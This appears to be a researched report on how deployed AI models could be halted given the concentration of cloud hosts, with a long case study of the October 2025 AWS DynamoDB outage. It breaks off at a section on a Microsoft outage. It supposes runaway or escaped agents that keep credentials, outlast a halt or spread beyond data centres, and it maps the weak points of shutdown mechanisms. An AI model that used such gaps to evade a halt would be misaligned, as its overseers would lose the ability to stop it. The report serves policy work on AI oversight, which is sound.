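# Cloud Concentration and the Ability to Halt a Misbehaving AI Deployment

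## What halting a deployed AI model involves, and who runs the machines

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out the machines inside. The industry calls the few cloud companies that operate at global scale hyperscalers. The main ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

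Halting a deployed model means stopping it everywhere it runs, temporarily or permanently. Someone might need to do this because a criminal is using the model to break into hospital computers, or because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) is doing damage that nobody asked for. Politicians and journalists often call the means of halting a model a kill switch. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

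Because so few companies run the machines, halting a model might take only a few phone calls. But these companies also run many other services on the same infrastructure, so a halt could do wide damage, and a breakdown at one of them could disable the means of halting the model. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing how a model reaches its users and who controls each step.

### The path of a request

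Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks an AI assistant to summarise a claim. The application, which the insurer built or bought, adds its own instructions to the request and sends the text over the internet to the model developer's service, along with a key, a long secret code that identifies the insurer as a paying customer. The service checks the key, counts the request against the customer's limits, usually runs filters for forbidden uses, and passes the text to a router. The router picks a group of machines that hold a copy of the right model and have room for more work. Those machines are in a cloud company's data centre. Their chips hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and compute the answer one word or part of a word at a time. The answer then returns to the clerk by the same route.

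An agent repeats this loop many times. Each answer contains an instruction, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Software called a harness carries out the instruction and sends the result back to the model as the next request. The harness may run in another company's cloud or on a laptop. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from making further decisions, but a program the agent has already started on another computer keeps running until somebody stops it too.

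Developers design their routers to keep answers coming when machines fail, which complicates a partial halt. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's share prospectus describes software, developed over years, that assigns work to different makes of chip across several cloud suppliers, partly to reduce dependence on any single supplier. If only one supplier switched Claude off, software of this kind could send the requests to the others. Switching a model off at one cloud company therefore halts it only if the developer stops routing requests elsewhere or every other host switches it off too.

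### Four ways a model reaches its users

The insurer in the example bought access from the developer. In that arrangement, the developer operates the service and can close one account or withdraw a model from everyone without asking the cloud company that owns the machines.

Many businesses buy through a cloud marketplace instead. Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry let a customer call models from several developers through its existing cloud account, with one bill and one set of access rules. According to the research group Epoch AI's data set *AI Chip Owners*, the hyperscalers' clouds all offer outside developers' models this way. The range has widened quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft held an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models until the two companies dropped it in April 2026. On 21 October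 OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud's catalogue of models, Model Garden. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) described an invite-only test of three models, which participants may not use in live products. OpenAI also sells through the AWS and Oracle marketplaces, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*.

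The company that sells a model through its cloud marketplace may not be the one that operates it. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reported the general release of a version of Claude that Anthropic runs and Google bills for. An official who knew only that a bank bought Claude through Google would not know which of the two companies to contact.

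A developer can also privately license the model itself to another company. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which is now non-exclusive, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. If a licensee runs its own copies, they will keep running after the developer shuts down its own service unless the licensee shuts them down too. Whether the developer can force the licensee to do so depends on their contract.

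Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. These open-weight models have no central service to shut off, although many people use them through the same large clouds.

### How a cloud company arranges its machines

Five terms recur whenever engineers describe a cloud failure, and a hotel chain offers an everyday example of each.

- Control plane: the software through which customers start, change and stop cloud resources and give people permission to use them. In the hotel this is the reception desk, which issues and cancels room keys.
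- Data plane: the machines and networks that do the customer's work once it has started. These are the rooms, where guests go on sleeping whether or not anybody is at the desk.
- Region: a geographic cluster of data centres. The chain's hotels in one city form a region.
- Availability zone: a part of a region that the company builds to fail separately. One hotel building with its own boiler and fuse box is a zone, since a burst pipe there leaves the other buildings dry.
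- Failover: the transfer of work to other machines when some fail, either automatically or by hand. When the boiler breaks, the chain moves the guests to its other hotel across the street.

Cloud engineers deliberately separate the control plane from the data plane so that running services continue when the control plane fails. This suits most customers, because a shop's website stays up while the tools for changing it are down. It is a problem for anyone trying to halt a model, because copies that are already running may continue during a control plane outage, when the ordinary means of stopping them is unavailable.

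Failover can also work against a halt. A cloud system generally cannot distinguish a machine switched off in an emergency from one that has broken. The control plane may start replacements in another zone within minutes unless the operator also changes the number of copies it is set to keep running.

### Who owns the machines

Two sets of figures measure different aspects of the concentration. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counts what businesses spend on all cloud infrastructure, including storage and databases unrelated to AI. This spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that AWS took 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Their combined share was 61 per cent, down from 62 per cent a year earlier. Google gained share almost entirely from the other two, while SpaceX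 (which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI) and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

Epoch AI counts AI chips by owner, converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, because chips differ in performance. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership of AI hardware therefore became more concentrated, while the three largest clouds' share of general spending barely moved. The count misses some chips, and the five companies include Meta, which has no cloud business. Epoch AI ranks Google first, because of the chips Google designs itself. A repost on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the other owners.

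| Host | Share of cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | AI computing power owned, in H100 equivalents | Frontier developers that use or have contracted for its machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | about 2.5 million | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 19% | just under 3.5 million | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google | 16% | the most of any company | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Oracle | 4% | just over 1 million | OpenAI |
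| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | no figure | xAI, Anthropic, Google |
| CoreWeave | 2% | no figure | OpenAI |

OpenAI uses the widest range of large hosts. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and Epoch AI also lists Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds a summer 2025 deal to run OpenAI's services on Google's cloud and a February 2026 plan to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Anthropic's three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports a series of contracts with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses a draft of the prospectus to put Anthropic's commitments at $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to AWS, and also lists smaller hosts such as Nscale and Lambda.

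For Google and xAI, by contrast, the developer and the main host belong to the same company. Google's models run mainly on Google's machines and xAI's on SpaceX's, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that SpaceX now rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic. An official who wanted to halt one of these models would deal with one company for most of the machines, but if that company refused, there would be no independent host to turn to.

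Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. During that year, roughly half of its capacity served users and the other half went to research and training. Halting every model OpenAI had deployed would therefore have meant idling the equivalent of roughly 850,000 H100s, spread across several cloud providers.

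Ownership is also a rough guide to who can shut the machines down. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, and a data centre developer or outside investors may own part of a site. Forlini describes a plan for a new Anthropic programme, Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners would secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic would lease computing capacity from them. Anthropic would then depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and anyone organising a halt would have to contact more companies.

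The United States has received 72 per cent of global AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Where someone can interrupt a model

In November 2026 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short brief for policymakers on emergency shutdown. It is organised around three terms. An intervention level is a layer at which someone can interrupt an AI system, from the physical hardware up to the software through which it acts. An intervention owner is the party with technical control at that level, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An intervention action is what the intervention owner does at that level.

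For a request like the insurance clerk's, the levels and their owners run roughly as follows:

- the application, where the company that built it can disconnect the model or shut out a user;
- the model service, where the developer or a marketplace operator can cancel a key or withdraw a model;
- the cloud account, where the cloud company can stop a customer's machines or suspend the customer;
- the network, where the cloud company and the carriers can block traffic;
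- the power supply, which the data centre's operator can disconnect.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level on this list includes both targeted and broad actions, so the list does not run from gentle to drastic. At the network level, an engineer can block a single internet address or cut the links between many. At the level of physical infrastructure, someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Withdrawing a model from the developer's service involves no hardware, but it may interrupt more people than unplugging a rack of servers would.

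The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through a paid account, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the address, restricting access to the service, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. Their harder case is an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge. Cancelling a key does little if the agent no longer depends on it. Several owners may then have to take broader measures together, which would cause more disruption for everybody else.

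### How long a halt takes

The time to halt runs from the first harmful act to confirmation that no copy is still acting. It has six stages: detecting that something is wrong, locating the copies responsible, deciding what to do, ordering the owners to do it, executing the order, and verifying that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues ask policymakers where the incident originates, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will check the result. These four questions correspond to the locating, deciding, ordering, and verifying stages.

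With several hosts, the first three stages happen more or less once, and the other three happen at each host in parallel. The total is then

time to halt = detecting + locating + deciding + the longest of (ordering + executing + verifying) at any one host.

A halt takes as long as the slowest host takes to comply. If two companies comply in five minutes but a third takes until Monday, the fast responses do not help much, particularly when the router can send work to the third.

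Executing a halt is often the easy stage. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He considers a global cutoff almost impossible. The global case is harder largely because the system must first be located. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing a runaway system through its internet address, but concede that finding it could be effectively impossible if it had spread to many personal computers.

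Deciding to halt a model takes time because the people in charge may have to act before they have the full facts, as Nitzberg observed. Vermeer argued that companies also have poor incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them business and help their competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, said that a company without the right policies in advance has no chance of making such a system work.

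A company can quickly order a halt to its own model, but getting another company to halt one can be slow. ControlAI, which campaigns for mandatory kill switches, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's model might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. It offers no measurements, so given its advocacy, the range is best read as a warning about missing contacts and procedures.

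Verifying is the easiest stage to forget. A cloud company can confirm that it has stopped every machine in a named account, but it cannot rule out that someone copied the weights elsewhere or that an agent opened a second account under another name. If a copy turns up, the process returns to the locating stage.

### The case that few hosts make a halt easier

A paper by Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, catalogues what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. In an appendix on emergencies, they describe shutdown as "relatively technically straightforward" so long as AI systems remain in data centres. In their optimistic scenario, a runaway system has reached only a limited number of data centres, which the authorities can easily find and shut off. Once a system has spread across personal computers,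 the remaining ideas are desperate, such as using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

Governments should therefore want AI computing in as few places as possible. Barnett and colleagues propose gathering AI chips into a small number of secure, registered data centres. They rate the idea's technological readiness as medium, meaning it would take significant effort in practice. They also want cloud companies to check customers' identities strictly, so that a runaway system could not simply rent more machines.

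In a 2024 report on computing power and AI governance, researchers from universities and industry called AI computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*). Outsiders can find it, deny it to people and count it, none of which is easy to do with an algorithm or a file. In the same year, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could serve as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in policing money laundering. The companies would keep records, verify what customers do with large amounts of computing power, and act against customers who break the rules. A regulator can supervise a handful of such companies far more easily than hundreds.

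### The case that few hosts make it harder

The other argument is that halting a model could also cut off customers who have nothing to do with it. Barnett and colleagues describe registered sites for AI chips, but hyperscalers sell general-purpose computing, and the three largest take 61 per cent of the world's spending on it. Hospitals, banks and government offices depend on the same regions, networks and login systems as the AI developers. Feldgoise and colleagues call the harm to such bystanders collateral damage and note that it tends to grow with the breadth of the action. Fear of this damage lengthens the deciding stage, because an official who can stop a model only by disconnecting a region will want to be very sure before acting.

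A halt disrupts fewer other cloud customers if the cloud company can target it narrowly. Suspending one developer's account hardly affects a hospital that uses the same cloud. But even a precisely targeted halt may disrupt hospitals that use the model itself. Narrow actions also rely most on the cloud company's software working properly.

One failure can also disable the tools needed to stop a model. To suspend an account, an engineer logs in through an identity system and uses the control plane, probably after a colleague has raised the alarm over a chat service. If all of these run in the affected region, the engineer may be unable to do anything while the model keeps running. The developer's staff may have the same problem, since their monitoring tools often run in the same cloud as the model.

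This risk depends on the choice of mechanism. Nitzberg suggested to Hall a chip that would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working. A network fault that blocks an ordinary stop command leaves the model running, but one that blocks Nitzberg's keep-alive signal would stop the model and all other work on those chips. Engineers can choose which way the system fails, but with a single channel to each chip they cannot avoid both kinds of failure.

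Commercial ties also complicate a halt. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both suppliers and competitors. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. Such a host has a motive to delay a halt that would hurt its investment, but also to be thorough if the halt would hurt a rival. With fifty hosts of modest size, each company's motives would matter less, but a halt would need the cooperation of many more companies.

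### What the number of hosts does to the odds

A simple sum shows how much the few-hosts argument can gain. Suppose that a regulator orders every host of a model to stop it, and that each host complies within the hour with probability 0.95. Suppose too that the hosts succeed or fail independently. The probability that all of them comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each host:

- for 3 hosts, 0.95³ ≈ 0.86;
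- for 50 hosts, 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

If each host has a 0.95 probability of complying within the hour, a complete halt in that time is likely with three hosts and very unlikely with fifty. Fifty hosts would match the odds of three only if each complied with probability 0.997. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but at any probability short of certainty, a complete halt becomes less likely as the number of hosts grows.

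The calculation counts only a complete halt as success. If the hosts carry equal shares of the work, an average of 5 per cent of the model's capacity is still running after an hour, whether there are three hosts or fifty. With three hosts, usually nothing is still running but occasionally a third of the capacity is, while with fifty, a small share nearly always is. If harm is proportional to capacity, as with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, the number of hosts does not affect the average harm. The number matters a great deal if one surviving copy is enough to continue an attack or spread again.

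The weak assumption is that the hosts comply or fail independently. If the staff of all three log in through the same identity service, and its failure is the only thing that ever prevents them from complying, each host still complies 95% of the time, but they all comply or fail together. The probability that all three comply rises from 0.86 to 0.95. The probability that none complies rises from 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) to 1 in 20, which is 400 times as high.

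If the shared fault adds to the hosts' separate failings, both figures are worse than in the independent case. With a 5 per cent chance that the common service is down and everything else unchanged, the probability that all three hosts comply is 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.81, and the probability that none complies is still about one in 20. The fault might also be more likely during the emergency than on an ordinary day, for instance if the misbehaving agent were attacking the cloud's own systems.

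A list of company names does not show how far real hosts share such weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. CoreWeave and Microsoft might therefore appear as separate hosts on a regulator's list but depend on the same building.

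## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Services that look separate can also be disrupted by a single fault inside one cloud company. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB failed in US-EAST-1, AWS's largest region, located in Northern Virginia. More than a hundred other AWS services soon had problems, and thousands of websites and apps crashed or slowed down. Engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours, but the region took more than fourteen to recover. Most customers' servers kept running all night while the software for managing them failed. An AI developer trying to stop a model in that region would have had to use that same software.

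The mechanism and times come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published three days after the outage. Two Amazon engineers have since described the response. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) is an interview with Gavin McCullagh, who worked on the incident from start to finish. *AWS re:Invent 2025* (Kazuya) is a transcript of a conference talk by Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB. All times are Pacific, three hours behind Virginia.

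### How the address disappeared

Many of AWS's own services keep their records in DynamoDB. To reach it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's numerical address by name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. In each region, DynamoDB sits behind hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. The DNS entry has to change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails, so software keeps it up to date.

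The software has two parts. The DNS Planner watches the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a text file that lists them and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor takes the latest plan and enters it in Route 53, AWS's directory service. Three Enactors do the same work independently, each in a different availability zone, so that updates continue if one breaks down.

The Enactors take turns by means of a lock. According to Howard, other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team could not let its own repair system depend on DynamoDB, so it stored the lock as a text record in Route 53. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. That night one Enactor lost out several times in a row and fell far behind. With the plan numbers that Howard used as an illustration, the failure went roughly like this:

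1. The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force. It is, so the Enactor starts applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses, and gets held up.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes dozens of newer plans. A fast Enactor applies plan 145 everywhere.
3. The fast Enactor begins its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock for the main regional address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It made its only check long before, so nothing prevents this.
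5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 as obsolete, although it is now the plan in force.

The entry for DynamoDB then contained no addresses, so programs that looked it up got a valid but empty reply and could not open new connections.

Normally the next plan would soon have corrected the entry. But whenever an Enactor installs a plan, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the previous plan so that an operator can restore it. Route 53 accepts both changes or neither. Because the active plan was gone, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the code could not handle that case. Every later update failed on all three Enactors, and the problem had to be fixed manually.

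Running three copies of the Enactor had protected the system against a broken machine, but all three ran the same code. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, points out that each mechanism involved in the outage was meant to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record.

### Why the recovery took so long

| Pacific time | What happened |
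|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 01:15 | A temporary fix restores DynamoDB for some of AWS's internal services |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the public entry; customers reconnect by 02:40 |
| 02:25 to 10:36 | Launches of new servers fail |
| 05:30 to 14:09 | Some load balancers have connection errors |
| 13:50 | Launches and server management return to normal |
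| 14:20 | AWS dates the end of the event |

The start and end times are slightly uncertain. AWS dates the failed launches from 02:25 in its overview but from 23:48 in its detailed account. Amazon said in a statement that day that all services had returned at 15:01, but some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 04:05 the next morning.

Diagnosis took the first fifty minutes. A smaller network fault had coincidentally begun in one zone seconds before the DynamoDB alarms, and the automated triage system pointed to the network. McCullagh told Gergely that the team worked on the wrong problem until 00:26. Howard said one alarm directly identified the cause, but the DynamoDB team alone had hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find it. For up to 15 minutes after the repair at 02:25, customers' systems still used cached results showing that the address did not exist.

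By then a second problem had built up in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers running on physical machines. Software called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down. EC2 does not place new virtual servers on a machine without a lease.

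When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region, but many attempts expired before it could finish them. As an invented example, suppose the manager can process 10 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can then finish 3,000 attempts in time. If 10,000 machines are waiting, most attempts expire and have to be queued again, so the manager works at full capacity without making progress. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 04:14 and restarted some of the manager's computers, which emptied their queues. The manager had restored all the leases by 05:28.

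The delayed launches had left a backlog for Network Manager, the software that gives new servers their network settings. It fell behind from 06:21, and new servers started up without a working connection. Load balancers then began running health checks on servers before their network was ready. A server would fail one check and pass the next, so the load balancers kept removing it and bringing it back. The extra checks overloaded the health check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service as well. Engineers turned that failover off at 09:36, and the connection errors stopped.

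AWS's own limits on requests accounted for the last few hours of the outage. Engineers had restricted launches so the backlog could clear, and they gradually relaxed the restrictions between 11:23 and 13:50.

### Whether a stop request would have worked

AWS said that virtual servers customers had started before the failure "remained healthy" throughout. A model already running on them could have kept responding if it did not depend on DynamoDB or another failed service.

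It is less clear whether customers could stop those servers. AWS writes that a physical machine with a lapsed lease needed a new one "before further instance state changes could happen". An instance is a customer's virtual server, and stopping or terminating it changes its state, so the plain reading is that stop and terminate requests were blocked. But AWS never states outright that such requests failed, and it mentions instances "terminated during the event", so some terminations did go through. A stop request probably worked if the physical machine's lease was still valid and got stuck if the lease had expired. AWS gives no count of either case.

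Login failures followed a different timeline. Between 23:51 and 01:25, customers with ordinary user accounts had trouble signing in to the AWS console, the website for managing cloud resources. Companies whose central staff login ran in Northern Virginia could not sign in through it at all. The service that issues temporary credentials, which programs and staff use in place of permanent passwords, had errors until 01:19 and again from 08:31 to 09:59. At midnight, a developer might not have been able to log in, though most leases would still have been valid. Login worked again by 02:00, after more of the leases had expired.

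Customers also could not open a support case until 02:40. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a system that looks up account details returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users.

If a server's lease had expired, a halt through the control plane might not have taken effect until 05:28, 5 hours and 40 minutes after the outage began. Confirming the halt might also have been hard, because EC2 relies on the lease to keep its record of each server's state correct. An engineer could have shut down a server from inside its operating system and still seen it listed as running.

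Removing an agent's permissions is another way to stop it, since without them it cannot open files or start machines. The data plane of AWS's Identity and Access Management service (IAM) checks every request against these permissions. *Appendix A* of AWS's guidance on isolating faults lists creating a role, attaching a policy and changing a password as control plane actions. TechSpot reported that during the outage AWS warned that updates to IAM might be having problems. A misbehaving agent with valid credentials could therefore have kept its access while its owner was unable to revoke it.

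The outage affected more than the models running in Virginia. AWS's *Global services* explains that most of the company's global services keep their control plane in a single region and distribute only the data plane worldwide. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, US-EAST-1 hosts the control plane of AWS Organizations, which businesses use to manage all their accounts together. On the night of the outage, some customers got errors when logging in to the console in other regions. Redshift customers everywhere could not use one kind of login because Redshift was calling IAM in Virginia.

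AWS advises customers to prepare for such failures through static stability, which means designing systems to keep running unchanged when they cannot reach the control plane. A developer who follows this advice needs a way to stop the model without using the control plane, such as a software version of Nitzberg's keep-alive signal. The developer could also refuse requests at its own service, as long as the tools for doing so do not depend on the failed region.

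Ordinary faults can leave a server stuck as well. Since August 2025, AWS has let customers force the termination of servers that hang while shutting down (*Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances*, 2025). The feature first gives the server a chance to shut down normally. Timm (2026), in *EC2 Instance Stuck in "Stopping" State after AWS Issue Last Night (MST)*, described a server that did not respond to stop or forced stop requests after a brief fault in the same region, then hung for over an hour after a terminate request. This is one customer's complaint, and the cause was probably broken hardware, but it illustrates that a cloud company can accept a stop request without completing it.

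### What Amazon's staff did by hand

Amazon's engineers had more options than its customers. At 01:15 they manually entered the correct DynamoDB addresses in the directory of an internal network, restoring IAM and the temporary credentials more than an hour before the public repair. To restore the public entry, they stopped the automation to keep it from interfering, deleted the broken record and created a new one pointing to a backup plan. Later they restarted the lease managers and overrode the load balancers' failover. With this much control, they could probably also have stopped a particular customer's servers, if only by cutting off their network or power.

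McCullagh told Gergely that preparing the change took time because automation had always edited these records and the DynamoDB team had never done it by hand. Howard said the team had rehearsed for a stalled system, but many of its emergency tools relied on a working Enactor. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down tired people in the middle of the night. The incident call also had to move to a backup conference system.

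The response also depended on particular people. McCullagh was not on call but joined because he thought he might be useful, and he messaged three experienced DynamoDB engineers himself. Seven engineers from that team eventually took part, including some who had built the Enactor. Together they had more than 50 years of experience at Amazon. If a model had needed stopping by hand during those hours, Amazon would have had to find engineers for that too, while its most experienced people were busy with the outage.

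The engineers did carry out one worldwide halt that night. They did not yet understand the race between the Enactors, but they knew it could occur in any region, so they switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation everywhere. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says they finished at 05:38, five hours after the team had identified DNS as the source of the outage. Restoring service came first, so the delay doesn't show how fast Amazon could have acted. Still, the company owned the software, knew where every copy ran and needed nobody's permission. It could also leave the automation off for days, because DynamoDB's addresses stay valid without new plans.

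Howard's team had considered a separate route for urgent DNS changes. The problem he raised is that engineers cannot be sure a rarely used route will work, while everyday changes constantly test the routine one. The same problem applies to a dedicated channel for halting AI models. However, the routine route is also the one likely to be congested or broken in a large outage. Regular drills on a separate route would partly address the problem, but a drill under normal conditions would not reproduce those of the October outage.

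### Which AI services went down

Perplexity, an AI search service, has the clearest record. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025) reproduces the company's status log, which lists problems with the website and API from 23:54 to 02:55, closely matching the DynamoDB failure. IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025) records a second wave of errors from 08:53 to 10:34, while load balancers were failing. Perplexity attributed both to AWS.

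ChatGPT appeared on most lists of affected services, including those in Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). OpenAI's own notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI ChatGPT* (2025), describe a narrower problem. For about two hours, people who use an employer's account had trouble logging in, and some users did not receive their text-message codes. OpenAI reported recovery at 02:43. Tom's Guide (2025) connected the problem to AWS in its live coverage. Users who were already signed in may not have noticed anything.

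SiliconANGLE also lists Amazon's assistant Alexa+ among the affected services, and TechSpot reported complaints that Alexa devices could not answer questions or sound preset alarms. Claude's website went down for eight minutes that day, from 11:04, but Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to a faulty software release by the company.

For OpenAI at least, the outage affected sign-in. That kind of outage prevents people from reaching a model without stopping it, and an agent that is already signed in can keep working. A cloud failure is therefore not a reliable way to halt a model.

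### Restarting after a mistaken halt

Officials will be more willing to halt a model if they can quickly reverse a mistaken halt. The October outage suggests that restarting a model could take much longer than halting it. AWS's machines were sound and the original fault was gone by 02:25, but bringing everything back at once overloaded the lease manager, then the network software, then the health checks.

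AWS has also switched off too much by mistake. In February 2017 an employee investigating a slow billing system meant to remove a few servers from S3, the company's storage service, but mistyped the command. This removed so many servers that two essential subsystems needed a complete restart, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and both had grown enormously. S3 was back to normal 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command.

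Restarting was slower still in November 2020, after a failure in Kinesis, a service that processes streams of data. Kinesis had many thousands of entry servers, and engineers could bring back only a few hundred an hour without overloading them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) records that recovery took from 10:07 a.m. until 10:23 p.m.

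When a developer has a choice, it should halt a model in a way that leaves the servers running. It can refuse all requests while the copies sit idle, and later let traffic return in stages. If it terminates the servers instead, it has to launch thousands of them again through the same software that failed in October, and another customer may have taken the machines in the meantime. A mass relaunch could also slow down everyone else in the region. But if an agent may have taken control of the servers themselves, the developer should terminate them and accept the slow restart, because leaving them on might not stop the agent.

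Safeguards against accidents can get in the way of a deliberate halt. After the 2017 mistake, AWS changed its removal tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before capacity falls below a minimum. After the 2025 outage, it announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Both limits are sensible, but someone who needs to stop every copy of a model wants to remove all the capacity at once. An emergency tool therefore needs an authorised way around such limits, which brings back the risk that a mistyped command will remove too much capacity.

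### Repairs, and earlier failures in the same region

By 22 October, the DynamoDB team had fixed the race condition and checked the repair by building a mathematical model of the system, in which a computer can work through the possible sequences of events. The team installed the new version in a first region on 24 October and in all regions by 28 October, when it turned the automation back on. The original design was correct, but small changes over the years had introduced the fault, so an inspection at launch would not have found it.

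AWS also promised new tests of the lease manager's recovery and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. The DynamoDB team is dividing its service into cells, separate copies that each serve some customers, and giving each cell its own DNS management so that one bad update cannot disable a region. That work is slow, partly because customers have to update their own software. On 28 October, after the DNS repair was finished, slow launches and request limits returned in one zone of the same region, according to IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2025). Surfing Complexity praised the openness of Howard's talk but regretted that its closing lessons did not cover how to design systems that people can repair more easily in an emergency.

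AWS lists 18 public reports on major failures since 2011, and at least 11 of them concern its Northern Virginia region. Four of the earlier ones compare as follows.

| Event | Approximate length | What set it off or failed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017, S3 | 4 hours | A mistyped command removed too many servers |
| November 2020, Kinesis | 17 hours | Added servers pushed the whole group past an operating system limit |
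| December 2021, internal network | 7 hours | An automatic expansion overloaded the links between two AWS networks |
| July 2024, Kinesis | 7 hours | One internal cell of the service degraded |

The last row comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*. For halting an AI deployment, the closest parallel to the October 2025 outage is the failure of December 2021. AWS (2021) reported that running servers were unaffected then too, but customers had trouble logging in to the console, launching servers and retrieving details of existing ones. Amazon's staff lost their monitoring data, and the system they use to deploy fixes slowed down. They also worked cautiously because many customers' applications were still running normally and a hasty change could have broken them.

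In several of these failures, AWS's emergency tools depended on the service that had failed. In 2017, staff could not update the public status page because its control panel used S3. In 2020, the tool for posting updates relied on another service that the Kinesis failure had disabled. AWS had a working backup tool that time, but support staff were unfamiliar with it and the first notices went out late.

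## Microsoft, Cloudflare and the outages that hit rival AI services together

The Amazon failure of October 2025 began in one region. On 12 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft's network spread around the world in under two hours and left most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, unable to reach their mailboxes. It also broke the parts of ChatGPT and Claude that connect to Microsoft's products. Ten weeks earlier, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all failed on the same morning.

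Nobody is likely to disconnect a large AI service as a test, so accidental outages like these are the main evidence about halting a model at the network level.

### How Microsoft's gateway failed

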